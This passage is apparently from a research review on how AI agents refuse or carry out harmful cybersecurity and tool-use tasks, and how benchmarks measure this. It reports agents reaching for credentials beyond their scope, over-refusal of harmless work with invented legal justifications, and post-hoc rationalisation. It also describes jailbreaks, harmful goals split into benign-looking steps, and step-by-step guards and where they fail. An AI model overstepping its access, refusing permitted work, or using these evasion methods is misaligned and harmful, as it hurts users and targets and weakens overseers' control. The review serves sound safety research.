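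Llama's figures should be read with some caution. It made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main results, but its starting rate in a later experiment in the same paper was 61%. The other models' rates differed much less between the two.

### Tools or wording

The matched prompts differ in wording as well as in the availability of tools, because the tool versions name specific tools and the chat versions mention none. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the gap to the tools alone. A request that names a tool may sound more like a routine instruction.

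In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm. They kept the wording of each request unchanged and varied the instructions and tools around it, from plain chat to a set-up with tools and an instruction to use them. A system prompt that described the model as an autonomous agent, without giving it any tools, had little effect on refusals. When the tools were visible, refusals fell in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for an answer in prose. Telling the models to act reduced refusals further.

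The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% with the tools visible and 10% when told to act. Gemma-4-12B refused 94%, 87% and 78%. An LLM judge identified refusals in chat, while a program checked the tool runs for the harmful call. This difference in measurement could account for some of the drop, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

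Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used the same prompts and rules with and without tools on one narrow task, transferring money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. In text, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on which of five framings the request used. Mistral 7B did no worse with tools than without them in two of the five framings. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show Mistral breaking the rules in up to 18% of text replies.

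### The refusal signal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mainly shapes a model's text, and that the model selects tool calls through a partly separate process. They present this as a hypothesis because they recorded only behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested a related idea by looking at models' internal activity.

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, then subtracted:

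r = (mean for harmful prompts) − (mean for benign prompts), rescaled to length 1.

The result is a "refusal direction", r. For a new prompt with vector x, the dot product x · r measures the strength of the refusal signal just before the model starts its reply. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing this signal from chat models suppresses refusals, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless requests.

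The signal was weaker when tools were available in every model except Llama, or four of the five. In all five, a weaker signal also predicted an unsafe call. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To find out whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues restored it. They measured the signal on the chat version of a request, then ran the tool version and overwrote its signal with the chat value. This eliminated only 24% of the unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 13% in Llama and 34% in Command R, though all of them should have disappeared if the weakening were the whole cause. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, but from a small set. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.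 The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether that call is safe.

Pushing the signal higher prevented more unsafe calls but had serious side effects. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. In Qwen, it made half of the output unusable. A gentler push reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing benign tool use.

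One possible reason for the partial result is that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. When the researchers removed the direction from Qwen and Gemma, the models refused harmful chat requests more often. They should have refused less often if that direction alone controlled refusal. Other layers or directions may also contribute to the decision.

Rodríguez and colleagues offer another explanation. In their models, the internal vectors still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones when tools were present, but the threshold for refusing was considerably higher than in chat. At the same measured level of harm, a model would often refuse in chat but go ahead with tools. If the same is true of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, returning the signal to its chat level would leave many requests below the higher threshold. This would fit the weak effect of restoring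 the signal, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two teams used mostly different models and measured their signals differently.

There is also evidence that training on text can affect tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 benign examples, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, calls for harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models kept making at least 94.9% of benign calls. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so the result is hard to interpret. They ran the training only once per model. Still, the three successes suggest that text and tool calls are not completely separate.

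### Distance from security work

Neither GAP nor *Behavior Beyond Text* centres on cybersecurity. The closest domain is GAP's IT infrastructure, where the tools expose service settings and credentials. It was one of the two hardest domains. Under the neutral prompt, the six models avoided forbidden calls in an average of 21% of infrastructure runs. With safety reminders, Claude avoided them in at least 98% of runs in each of the other five domains but only 75% in infrastructure. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it would follow good security practice. It then tried to read four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The runtime rules blocked those calls.

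Even these scenarios mostly concern data that the user should not see. None of them involves an agent probing a network or exploiting a flaw, where the same tool call can be right or wrong depending on who owns the target.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used 150 matched cybersecurity requests from a public question-and-answer site, but varied the conversation before the request rather than the tools. Across eight models, compliance with the 50 ambiguous requests was 75.3% with no earlier conversation. With an earlier conversation, it ranged from 57.8% to 81.0%, depending on whether the assistant appeared to have refused or accepted before. The study shows that responses to security requests depend on context, but it does not estimate the effect of adding tools.

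The models and scaffolds are also very different from those of a current security agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, in a scaffold with no memory or planning. The researchers graded the calls without executing them, so the models never saw a result or had to decide what to do next. GAP returns results and allows up to ten turns, but its runs averaged only one to three exchanges with the model. Even a routine check of one server's updates takes longer, and runs this short can't test whether an agent that starts a legitimate job will stop when it discovers many calls later that it has left its scope.

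## Benchmarks of harmful tasks spread over many steps

A low success rate on long harmful tasks can mean either that an agent refused or that it got stuck. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scored refusal and competence separately. Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute released the benchmark in October 2024, and later studies still use its tasks.

### AgentHarm and its scoring

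AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a particular order. Each also comes in four versions, with full or partial details and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, for a total of 440. The requests are openly malicious, so it is hard to argue that an agent should have helped.

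Every harmful task has a harmless version. For example, one harmful task is to order a forged passport, and its harmless version is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Scores on the harmless versions show how well an agent can do this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

The synthetic tools are short programs that imitate real ones and have no effect outside the test. A search tool returns a prepared list of results, and an email tool reports success without sending anything. Each task has a handwritten checklist. A program might check that the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and an LLM judge might check only whether the agent asked for the right thing in the email. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit. A separate LLM judge reads all the agent's messages to decide whether the agent refused, since a refusal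 can come after several tool calls.

The harm score is the average over all the tasks, so

harm score = (1 − r) × (average score without a refusal) + r × (average score with a refusal),

where r is the refusal rate. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and averaged 90.1% on the rest. That accounts for 46.0 points of its harm score of 48.4%. The other 2.4 points came from runs that the judge counted as refusals, which is what one would expect if the agent sometimes completed a step or two before it declined.

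The table shows some of the original results, without any jailbreak. The last two columns leave out refused runs.

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Score on harmful tasks it did not refuse | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
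| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 33.2% | 38.6% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a lower harm score because it was worse at the tasks, including the harmless ones. The Llama models also had trouble writing tool calls in the required format, which partly explains their low harm scores.

Scoring refusal and skill separately also shows whether a jailbreak weakens an agent, since some jailbreaks make a chatbot comply but leave it less capable. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted a general-purpose chatbot jailbreak for agents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. The model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused, almost the same as its score on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak removed most refusals with no visible loss of skill. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused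 slightly more often with the jailbreak than without it.

The refusal rates also depended on the standing instructions. Adding a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, and to give that rule priority, raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. The default instructions told every agent not to ask the user follow-up questions. This matters little when the user openly asks for a crime, but it would make the design a poor fit for ordinary security work, where asking who owns a server is often the right response.

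### Newer models on the same tasks

Li and colleagues ran eleven newer models on 50 of AgentHarm's public tasks, without a jailbreak. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the lowest unsafe scores, at 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 20%. Grok 4.20 had by far the highest score, at 74%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the harm scores from 2024. They appear to be the share of tasks on which the agent earned full marks, so a partly completed task would count as zero. The different measure probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because GPT-4o usually earned most of the marks on tasks it accepted. But Li and colleagues report no scores on the harmless versions of the tasks, so it is hard to say how much a small model's score of 6% reflects refusal rather than inability.

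With 50 tasks per model, the uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and from 11% to 33% for Kimi K2.5. AgentHarm without a jailbreak can still identify a model like Grok 4.20, but it provides little evidence about how the other ten rank, as most of them now recognise openly malicious requests.

### Harm assembled from plausible steps

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 2,653 tasks, most of which hide a harmful aim inside what looks like routine software work, split over several instructions. Each step looks reasonable, but completing the task causes harm. The tasks cover ten kinds of computer security harm, such as data theft, destruction of files and persistent unauthorised access. To pass, an agent has to recognise that the steps lead to harm and stop.

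The agents run real commands inside isolated containers or restricted sessions. Feng and colleagues used three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow. The models were mostly open-weight ones from Chinese developers. None was Claude, so the Claude Code results are for Anthropic's scaffold running other companies' models. Gemini 3 Flash judged from the trajectory and a statement of the harmful objective whether the agent had carried out that objective. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which it judged that the agent had.

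| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Feng and colleagues stress that many of the rates are high, but the differences between scaffolds seem at least as important. Qwen2.5-72B looks fairly safe in two of the scaffolds and very unsafe in the third. Kimi-K2 is much safer than Kimi-K2.5 in Claude Code but much less safe in OpenClaw. A developer who tests a model in one scaffold therefore learns little about how it will behave in another.

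The study does not isolate the cause. The scaffolds differ in their standing instructions, how they route tool calls and what they permit, and any of these could matter. Some of the low rates could also come from agents that failed at the task rather than refused it. Unlike AgentHarm, AgentHazard has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't be used to distinguish failure from refusal.

Feng and colleagues also had the judge assess one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at successive points in the task. It judged 23% of the IFlow runs harmful after the first step and 68% after the third. In OpenClaw the rate rose from 30% to 68%. Their conclusion that a single-turn test would miss most of the harm holds for IFlow and, narrowly, for OpenClaw, but not for Claude Code, where the rate was already 34% after the first step and ended at 43%. The first steps of these tasks may be less harmless than intended,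 or the agent may have done more than it had been asked to do so far.

Small differences between these rates may not mean much. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in Claude Code, the rate over the whole task is 43.0% in this analysis but 57.8% in the main results. The percentages in the table above correspond to counts out of 1,000 tasks, not 2,653, so the two analyses may have used different tasks. The tasks are also shorter than the word "trajectory" suggests, since fewer than half have four or more steps.

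### Where to put the check

An agent that reads only the request is unlikely to catch this kind of harm. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three places where it could be caught. The researchers, at Purdue University, generated about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that never state a harmful purpose but would produce something harmful if carried out. They gave the requests to nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents.

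Refusal at the prompt is the ordinary kind, in which the model has only the user's words to go on.

In a step-by-step check, a guard examines every action the agent proposes. The guard described in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, is a language model that receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The scaffold executes allowed actions. If the guard blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation and the agent proposes another action, up to a fixed number of retries.

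In a dry run, the model writes out the actions it would take and their likely consequences before acting, then uses that forecast to judge the request. None of the actions are executed, so a mistake does no harm.

Xu and colleagues found that the check at each step detected significantly more harmful requests than refusal at the prompt, although a "non-trivial fraction" still got through. The dry run achieved a meaningful part of this improvement without executing anything. The agents' performance also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a benchmark that covers only one area, such as malware, could misrepresent an agent's safety in others.

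The success of the dry run suggests that the models failed partly because they did not think ahead. They often knew enough to see where a request led, and did better when they had to use that knowledge. This is encouraging, because a single forecast takes much less computation than a separate check of every action. But a forecast can include only what the model could guess at the start. If an agent learns at its ninth call that a server belongs to a hospital, only a check during the run could help.

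Checks at each step have a cost that a study of harmful requests can't show. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability f, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful interruption in a harmless run of n actions is then

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a 50-action task is about 39%. Real errors are probably not independent, and an agent can often recover from a block by rewording the action. Still, a guard that seems accurate on single actions can be a nuisance over a long task.

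*CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run code, reports the same weakness that Xu and colleagues set out to test. Its agents resisted explicit threats well but failed systematically when the hazard was implicit. The labels in tests like these are somewhat uncertain, because removing the stated purpose from a request also removes one way to tell an attacker from a defender. Xu and colleagues relied on a panel of LLM judges to confirm that each request would still produce something harmful. Saebo and colleagues' human specialists disagreed about nearly a fifth of software-flaw demonstrations, even though they only had to label each one safe or risky. Some of the requests counted as misses in the Purdue results could therefore be ones that a sensible agent might help with.

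### Splitting a job across separate requests

In AgentHazard, a single agent receives all the steps. A person can also send the steps in unrelated conversations, or to several different models, and combine the results afterwards, so that no single conversation contains the harm.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight attack tasks within reach of a script kiddie, an unskilled attacker who depends on other people's tools. They split each task into substeps that look benign and found that models from mid-2025 rarely refused to help with them.

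It isn't obvious that the models should have refused more. If a substep is ordinary programming, declining it is over-refusal, and a model that declined every substep that could be part of an attack would be useless to programmers. The refusal rate on substeps is therefore a poor measure of safety, whether high or low. It would be more informative to know whether the combined substeps produce a working attack, and whether the person could have built it without the model.

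Splitting a harmful task into steps takes skill, and this planning may be what an unskilled attacker finds hardest. A benchmark whose tasks are already divided leaves the planning out, so it can show that a model will supply the parts but not that a novice would have known which parts to ask for.

A developer might still catch a harmful task split across several requests by reading a user's requests together, as Linder and colleagues recommend. AgentHazard provides some evidence on this by testing four safeguard classifiers on the text of its tasks, without the agent's actions. Given only the first step, no classifier flagged more than about 4% of tasks. Given all the steps at once, the best classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27%, and the other three flagged 15% to 17%. Even then, all four missed most of the tasks. Without harmless tasks for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the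 increase is real detection and how much comes from longer texts being more likely to contain something alarming. The three weaker classifiers were versions of one model at different sizes and performed almost identically, which suggests to Feng and colleagues that the training data limits their performance.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues found that four agent benchmarks ranked models in almost unrelated orders, but the four measure different things. Only AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful requests from the user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break ethical or legal rules when under pressure to meet a target. An agent could easily be good at one of these and bad at another, so the different rankings do not necessarily mean that the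 benchmarks are unreliable.

InjecAgent and AgentHarm also hardly ranked the models. Of the eleven models with complete results, ten failed no cases on InjecAgent, and Grok 4.20 failed one in 50. AgentHarm clearly separated only Grok from the rest. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench.

The AgentDojo scores are odd because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the planted instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. A scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency. Li and colleagues computed the score as one minus AgentDojo's "security" measure, so the scores would be reversed if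 that measure already counted successful attacks.

Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the results would be much more consistent if it had. The three models would score zero on both tests of planted instructions, and Grok would be the least safe of the eleven on all four benchmarks. Agreement recalculated from the rounded scores would be about 0.56, compared with 0.19 using the column as printed and 0.10 in the paper. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict each other. Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K2.5 swapped order between scaffolds within one benchmark, which is better evidence that rankings change easily.

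### Automated judges and simulated tools

AgentHarm's results hint at how much an LLM judge can distort a score. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30% of the tasks private and ran some of the models on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score, which depends mostly on the checklists, was nearly the same on the public and private tasks, at 13.5% and 12.0%. Its refusal rate, which depends on the judge, fell from 85.2% on the public tasks to 73.5% on the private ones, and its average score on tasks it had not refused fell from 91.0% to 37.4%. Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern. The agents may have attempted a larger share of the private tasks and done them poorly, but the results would look the same if the judge had missed some refusals and counted them as failed attempts.

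AgentHazard relies much more heavily on its judge, because the judge alone decides the outcome. Telling the judge the harmful objective makes judging easier, but may also bias it toward seeing that objective in ambiguous runs. One warning sign in the step-by-step results is that, in all three scaffolds, the share of runs judged harmful was a few points lower at the end of the task than after the third step. Harm already done doesn't go away, so if both figures cover the same tasks, either the judge judged some of them differently the second time or the runs differed.

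Judging a trajectory is hard in general. Li and colleagues cite R-Judge, a 2024 test of whether models can recognise risks in records of agents' behaviour. GPT-4o was right 74.4% of the time, and most other models did little better than chance. Current models are surely better, but a benchmark should still test how accurate its own judge is. Li and colleagues' AgentHarm comparison used GPT-5.4 to grade every model, including itself. ODCV-Bench's grading was more careful, using four judges and leaving out each judge's verdicts on models from its own family. The judges agreed well, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

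Synthetic tools are less of a problem for testing whether an agent will refuse an openly criminal request, because the request contains nearly everything the agent needs to know. They are a poor way to measure how much damage the agent could do. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that their tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, and describe the tasks as proxies for harm. Fixed tools also leave an agent little to discover, so they can't test whether it would find out that a target is off limits.

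Li and colleagues argue that unrealistic settings make agents look too safe, because an agent that lacks the means to cause harm can be mistaken for one that chose not to. They class 34 of the 40 benchmarks in their review as sandboxed, with only four using containers of real software and one using live systems. As evidence, they compare OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents a real command line and browser, with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of risky tasks in OpenAgentSafety, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu. The argument is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the two benchmarks test different models on different tasks and 23.9% was the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu.

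The tasks in these tests are also shorter than real jobs. AgentHarm's tasks use three or four tools on average. An agent on a real job can run for hours, and when its record grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for this.

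## A refusal benchmark built on web security tasks

To test whether an agent will find out that a target is off limits, a benchmark needs targets that the agent can inspect. The CRF Benchmark, which Jones and colleagues published in June 2026 along with their proposed rules, uses working websites for this. (CRF stands for Cybersecurity Refusal Framework.)

### Three tiers and eight models

The benchmark has 29 challenges in three tiers. The first tier has 20 demonstration servers, each with one deliberate flaw and nothing of value on it. The second puts the same 20 flaws in realistic production settings. The third has nine planning tasks, in which the agent studies one feature of a live website and writes a plan for testing it, without attacking anything. Every challenge is associated with one of Jones and colleagues' red domains, where an agent should always refuse. But the agent should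 help with the first tier, because those servers are obviously fake when inspected.

The eight models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Each ran five times on every challenge, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and with full autonomy. The researchers included only models from American companies because the targets are American, and they did not want to decide how a foreign model should treat American targets.

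Automated judges graded the runs. The proficiency judge passed an agent if it named the type of flaw, found where it was and showed how to exploit it. The refusal judge recorded whether the agent declined. In the second and third tiers, an awareness judge also recorded whether the agent had first gathered information about the target.

| Model | Refused, demonstration servers | Utility | Refused, realistic settings | Refused, planning tasks | Recognised planning site as real |
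|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less | 0% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less | 4% | 44% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 13% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 98% |

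### Usefulness on harmless servers

For the first tier, Jones and colleagues combine skill and willingness into one number:

utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate).

Proficiency is the share of the 20 challenges that the agent solved when the servers were clearly demonstrations. The refusal rate comes from separate runs in which the same servers appeared under the names of real organisations. Since the servers were still harmless, every refusal in those runs was an over-refusal.

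Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the highest utility, at 74%. Dividing that by the 87% of runs it did not refuse gives a proficiency of about 85%. The same calculation gives about 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the two were almost equally skilled, but Opus refused so often that its utility was only 13%. The three models that refused everything had zero utility, which would be true regardless of their skill. Nemotron almost never refused, but its utility was only 2% because it could hardly solve anything.

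The product only approximates the share of tasks an agent would complete. Suppose an agent can solve half the challenges and refuses half. The formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the solvable challenges the agent refuses.

A more serious problem is that an agent gets the same utility score whether it inspects each server and correctly concludes that it is fake or never considers refusing at all. Jones and colleagues think Gemini's score reflects a general reluctance to refuse, and they say it therefore also indicates a higher risk.

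Some models over-refused without looking closely at the target. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified their over-refusals by citing American computer-crime law and the address of a "real production website", though no such website was behind it. The researchers conclude that the models' refusals followed surface features of the request rather than the nature of the target.

### Refusing after a look

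Under the proposed rules, models should refuse in the realistic settings. Six of the eight refused in at most 5% of runs, and three of those six never refused. (Jones and colleagues' ICML abstract lists all six at 0%.) GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of runs.

Only 18 of the 800 runs followed the approach Jones and colleagues propose, in which the agent inspects the target first and then refuses. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of these runs and GPT-5.1 Codex Max for three.

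The 18 runs measure how agents reached a decision. The two OpenAI models alone refused 83 times, mostly without inspecting anything, which might satisfy someone who only wants hospitals left alone. But GPT-5.2 also refused every harmless demonstration server, so its immediate refusals are weak evidence that it could distinguish a hospital from a demonstration server.

Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 21% followed an inspection of the target. Finding out whether inspection leads an agent to refuse requires a different figure, the share of inspected runs that ended in refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 49 of its 100 runs without inspecting the target, so it inspected at most 51. It refused 13 of those, which puts its refusal rate after inspection at 25% or higher. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 4%.

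A high awareness rate is easy to reach here because the judge records whether the agent gathered information, not whether it understood what it found or considered stopping. Tasks in both of these tiers begin with exploring the site, so an agent that follows instructions will usually count as aware, while one that refuses immediately will not. On the planning tasks, six of the eight models had awareness rates of 98% to 100% and never refused.

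Seven of the eight models refused tasks on harmless demonstration servers more often than tasks on realistic targets, the reverse of what the rules require. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on the demonstration servers and none on the realistic targets. The wording of the task also changes between tiers, and wording alone can change refusal rates a great deal, so these results don't establish that realism makes models less cautious. A cleaner experiment would give the agent identical instructions for a real target and a fake one, so that it could tell them apart only by inspecting them.

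The margins of error are also too narrow for general claims. They cover only how much the results varied over five trials of the same challenges, and results might also change with different challenges. Twelve of the 20 challenges concern the power grid, and six of those are variations on one type of flaw on one company's site. The benchmark may therefore contain fewer than 20 independent tests.

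Using one scaffold for all eight models keeps the comparison simple, but the scaffold belongs to the developer of the only two models that refused often. AgentHazard's results varied considerably between scaffolds, so the Claude and Gemini models might have behaved differently in another one.

### Recognising a real system

An agent might continue because it doesn't realise that a target is real. To check this, Jones and colleagues cut each transcript just after the agent's first look at the site and asked the model whether the site seemed to be a production system or a test environment. The models recognised the site as real 44% to 98% of the time on the planning tasks and 25% to 98% of the time in the realistic settings. GPT-5.1 Codex Max recognised 98% of the planning sites as real and refused none of the tasks.

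The researchers find this "particularly troubling". It rules out ignorance of the target as a full explanation. But professional testers work on production systems every day, so an agent could recognise one without recognising that the job is wrong. The agent also might never have asked itself the question during the run.

*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate software through its screens, on harmful tasks and closely matched benign ones. When the researchers showed the models a task's pages and asked directly whether the agent should stop, models that reasoned before answering said yes on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the benign ones. Yet when run as agents, these models still confirmed the harmful actions. Without that reasoning, the models distinguished the two kinds of task much less well, answering yes on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38%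 to 44% of the benign ones.

Agents' answers also depended on where they had read the decisive fact. They said to stop on 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when it was on the record in front of them, but on 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Jones and colleagues asked their question straight after the first look, so an agent that passes their check may no longer be using the information twenty commands later.

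*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, proposes a measure for this problem, the "Safety Awareness–Execution Gap":

gap = share of misuse tasks recognised as harmful − share refused at the first step.

It found that safety-related neurons in two models were much less active when the model carried out a harmful task than when it judged one. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied a related problem in three model architectures. Simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity while they judged an action could still recover safety information when the models were choosing an action. But interventions based on those judgements had only a weak effect on the choice, so getting a model to recognise harm more reliably might not make it refuse more often.

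Jones and colleagues also asked agents that had completed a task why they had done so. In the planning tier, the agents cited a defensive purpose in 69% of their answers, though the instructions had not mentioned one. Some models added afterwards that the user should disregard the work if they lacked permission, and Claude Opus 4.5 apologised and asked for proof of authorisation. The researchers call such concerns "post-hoc and quite worthless", partly because anyone could forge the proof. They still use the same answers to explain why the models complied, but the answers are weak evidence because a model may produce a plausible justification for whatever is already in its transcript. The question about the target is somewhat better evidence because it comes before most of the work, when there is less to justify.

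### Whether refusing was right

The planning tasks produced the fewest refusals. They are also the tasks where refusing is hardest to defend as the only right answer, because writing a plan for testing a login page is different from exploiting it. Jones and colleagues concede this and attribute the low refusal rates largely to the change in the task. They argue that planning is still a reasonable proxy for risk, because the user could carry out the plan by hand, ask the agent to do it next, or give the plan to a less cautious model.

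Its value as a proxy depends on the quality of the plans, which the benchmark does not grade. Jones and colleagues report that most of the models tried the same standard web flaws on every site and moved on quickly when a first attempt failed. An attacker might learn little from such a plan beyond what is in a textbook, but would find it much more useful if it identified a specific weakness in a payment system.

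Because the benchmark covers public websites, its "critical infrastructure" targets include mundane pages, such as a job search and a parking-booking page. The researchers acknowledge that the highest-stakes systems are internal, and that this kind of test mostly can't reach them.

Other standards would also mark some of the same runs differently. Anthropic's July list puts scanning of publicly accessible systems in its low-risk category, and Anthropic expects to allow much of that category. Linder and colleagues would judge the substance of the plan and how far it helped an attacker. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects the choice between refusing and complying. It argues that the safe course is usually to do the task within the limits of what the agent may touch, and that refusal is the extreme case where those limits allow nothing. A binary refusal score can't show whether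 an agent respected a limit, because it would count both an agent that read one public page and an agent that probed the whole site as complying.

The 0% refusal rates are therefore clear failures under the red-target rule, but not under every reasonable rule. Jones and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet truly measure robustness in this field, because there is no consensus on what agents should refuse.

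### Refusing and failing

Two models, Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron, often failed because they lacked general skill as agents. Separate scores for proficiency and refusal show this, but not what the agent did at the moment it could have caused harm.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated that moment for phone-use agents. They took 700 decision points from real phone sessions, such as a payment screen that the user had not authorised, and asked each model for its next action. The action could be safe, unsafe or neither. "Neither" covered malformed actions, taps in the wrong place and anything else that did not engage with the decision. Their main analysis uses 684 of these points. The table shows four of the eight agents.

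| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe, when it did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, almost as often as Claude, but it took the safe action in only 19.0%. In the rest of the cases where it avoided the unsafe action, it failed to do anything relevant, so that part of its apparent safety could disappear as the model became more capable. Claude and MobileAgent were equally good at ordinary tasks but made very different choices in safety-related ones, so greater skill doesn't reliably bring better judgement.

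The last column leaves out the failures. AutoGLM looks better than Kimi there, but its rate covers only the 28.5% of cases where it managed to do something relevant, and those may well have been the easier ones. Comparing the agents therefore requires all three rates.

A security agent can refuse at many points in a run, and studies count these refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) treats a message as a refusal if it makes no tool call and contains an apology, a statement of inability or a policy phrase, or if the provider's content filter stopped it. The paper counts refused runs differently on its two benchmarks, so the two refusal rates measure different things. On one, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either its last message matches these phrases or its log contains a filter block. On the other, a match anywhere in the run is enough, so an agent can refuse, try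 again and still earn points.

*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, reports refusals as an annotation separate from the score. For the two agents that used Claude Code, it found 86 refusal messages in 66 runs, so counting messages would overstate the number of affected runs. All of the messages came from a block on the provider's side. Some runs continued afterwards, so treating every block as the end of a run would miss what the agent did next. The counts are minimums because some transcripts were missing.

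### Lessons from a joint testing exercise

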